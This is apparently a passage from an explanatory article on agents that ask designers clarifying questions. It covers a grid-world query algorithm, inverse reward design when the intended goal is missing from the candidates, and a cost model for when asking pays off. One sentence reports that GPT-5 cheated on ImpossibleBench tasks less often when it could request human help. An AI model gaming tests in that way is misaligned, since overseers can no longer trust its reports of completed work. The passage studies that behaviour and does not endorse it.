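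The process ends when the agent finds a suitable policy, runs out of states to ask about, or finds that the linear program has no solution. In the last case, no policy meets all the expectations the designer has confirmed. If the cheese is walled in and the designer confirms that the mouse must reach it, the agent should therefore recognise that it can't succeed.

The published constraint for a required state would prevent this, because it requires only a visit frequency of at least 0, which every policy satisfies. Mechergui and Sreedharan presumably intended a small positive threshold. In their linear program, a single visit after n steps counts as γⁿ, where γ is the discount factor. With a threshold of 0.01 and γ = 0.9, the program would accept a state up to 43 steps away and treat anything further as unreachable. The feasibility evaluator for planning agents had a similar difficulty with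 distant states.

If the maze has no cheese and the state records only the mouse's position, the mouse can still satisfy the expectation by going to the square where the designer thought the cheese was. The state also has to record whether the cheese is there.

The algorithm also can't represent a designer who would accept either of two pieces of cheese. If the pieces are equally close, some optimal policies go to the left one and others to the right one. Neither piece is on the "possibly required" list, because that list includes only states that every optimal policy visits. A mouse that stays at its starting point breaks none of the listed expectations. Mechergui and Sreedharan's general framework can express "visit at least one of these states", but this algorithm considers each required state separately.

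### What the questions achieved

Mechergui and Sreedharan tested the algorithm in five kinds of grid world, with the designer's beliefs slightly wrong in each. It asked between 1.4 and 14.25 questions on average, depending on the type and size of grid. In the 9-by-9 maze, it asked an average of 7.5 questions and took 35 seconds. The largest average came from an 11-by-11 grid, so the algorithm asked about only a small fraction of the 121 squares.

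The researchers compared it with a simplified version of inverse reward design, which broke between 0.9 and 6 expectations on average. This version rewarded every state that might be required, penalised every state that might be forbidden, and optimised the total. It did not calculate the probabilities of different rewards and could not ask questions. The comparison shows that asking can prevent mistakes, but it is not a fair test of inverse reward design as Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proposed it.

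The query algorithm broke no expectations because any policy it finds is guaranteed to meet them if the answers to its questions are correct. In the experiments, a program answered from a list of the true expectations. Real designers may misunderstand a question about a particular square, or may not know what they want there. An algorithm that had to infer the designer's beliefs about the environment could also leave a required state off its lists and never ask about it.

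### When the intended goal is not among the candidates

All these methods choose from a limited set of possible goals. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues say that inverse reward design can't be expected to work well unless that set contains a reasonable approximation of the true reward. They give the example of terrain types described by their red, green and blue values, where the candidate rewards can only be weighted sums of those values.

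In the yellow line example, suppose the designer wants yellow objects but not red or green ones. Yellow has high red and green values, so a reward that is a weighted sum of those values gives yellow a + b, where a is the reward for pure red and b the reward for pure green. If red and green are both worth 0, yellow must be worth 0 too. A least-squares fit to targets of 1 for yellow and 0 for red and green sets a = b = 1/3, which gives yellow a reward of 2/3 and red and green 1/3 each.

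An observer could tell from these errors that the intended reward may be missing from the set, but only if the examples include red and green objects. If every example is yellow or black, any weights with a + b = 1 fit perfectly. Poor fit can reveal that the set of candidates is incomplete only when the evidence covers cases where the intended goal differs from the candidates.

An agent can also overlook a poor fit if it compares its candidates only with each other. Suppose one candidate gave a designer's series of choices a probability of 0.001 and the other gave it 0.0001. If both candidates were equally likely beforehand, Bayes' rule now gives the first a probability of 91%. The agent may seem confident even though neither candidate predicted the choices well. It should also compare the probability that the best candidate gave these choices with the probability it would normally give a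 series of choices if it were correct.

Freedman and colleagues advise falling back on a safe policy when a person makes a supposedly impossible choice, which is an extreme version of this check. In a milder version, the agent could lower its estimate of how reliably people pursue any of the candidate goals, and would then learn less from each choice. But a careless person with a listed goal and a careful person with an unlisted one may make the same choices. A clear pattern in the errors, such as always avoiding cables, points to a missing goal, while scattered errors point to carelessness.

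A question can also leave out the answer the overseer wants to give. In the CoinRun experiment, the overseer chose between two images, so one bit was enough, but it would not be if the overseer wanted neither outcome or would accept both. The yellow-line test has at least four plausible goals, and a designer who wanted only yellow lines needs a way to say that the test maze contains nothing to find.

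### When it is worth asking

A question takes up someone's time, so an agent that asks constantly may be less useful than one that sometimes guesses. Suppose a completed task is worth 1, the wrong task is worth 0, and the agent has a probability q of guessing which one the user meant. If a question costs c and always settles the matter, asking is better when

c < 1 − q.

An agent with two equally likely interpretations of a task should ask which one was meant if asking reduces the task's value by at most half. If the agent is 95% sure of one interpretation, the limit falls to 5%. If a wrong guess also does harm worth h times the task's value, the limit becomes (1 − q)(1 + h) times that value, where q is the probability that the agent's preferred interpretation is right. For an agent that is 95% sure which folder to delete, with h = 9, the limit is half the task's value.

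Most of the reward lost by asking questions may be lost on tasks whose instructions were already clear. Suppose the agent earns 1 for satisfying the intended goal and 0 otherwise, and each question reduces its reward by c. Suppose also that 10% of tasks are ambiguous, with two equally likely interpretations, and the agent always guesses correctly on the rest. Asking every time gains 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.05 per task before subtracting c, so it is worthwhile only if c is below 0.05. If the agent instead recognises 80% of ambiguous tasks and asks needlessly on 5% of clear ones, it gains 0.04 per task but asks on only 12.5% of tasks, so asking is worthwhile if c is below 0.32. These numbers are invented, but they show that recognising an ambiguous task can matter more than reducing c.

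The two 2023–2024 methods differ in how widely an answer can be reused. In CoinRun, a single answer applied to all 50,000 test levels, so its cost per level was negligible. The answer raised the success rate from 65.42% to 71.70%. If the agent had needed a new answer for every level, asking would have been worthwhile only at less than 0.063 coins per question. Mechergui and Sreedharan's agent asks about individual squares, and the answers may be useless in the next maze.

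Language-model agents can ask for clarification in ordinary words, but they often need permission or training to do so. In *ImpossibleBench*, GPT-5 cheated far less when it could request human help, and Tong and colleagues used a graded reward that favours asking for a missing premise. In both experiments the exchange ended with the request, so neither measured whether the model would have used an answer well.

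A user who hasn't decided between two outcomes has no answer yet when asked which one they meant. The question is still useful because it prompts them to choose before they see what the agent does.
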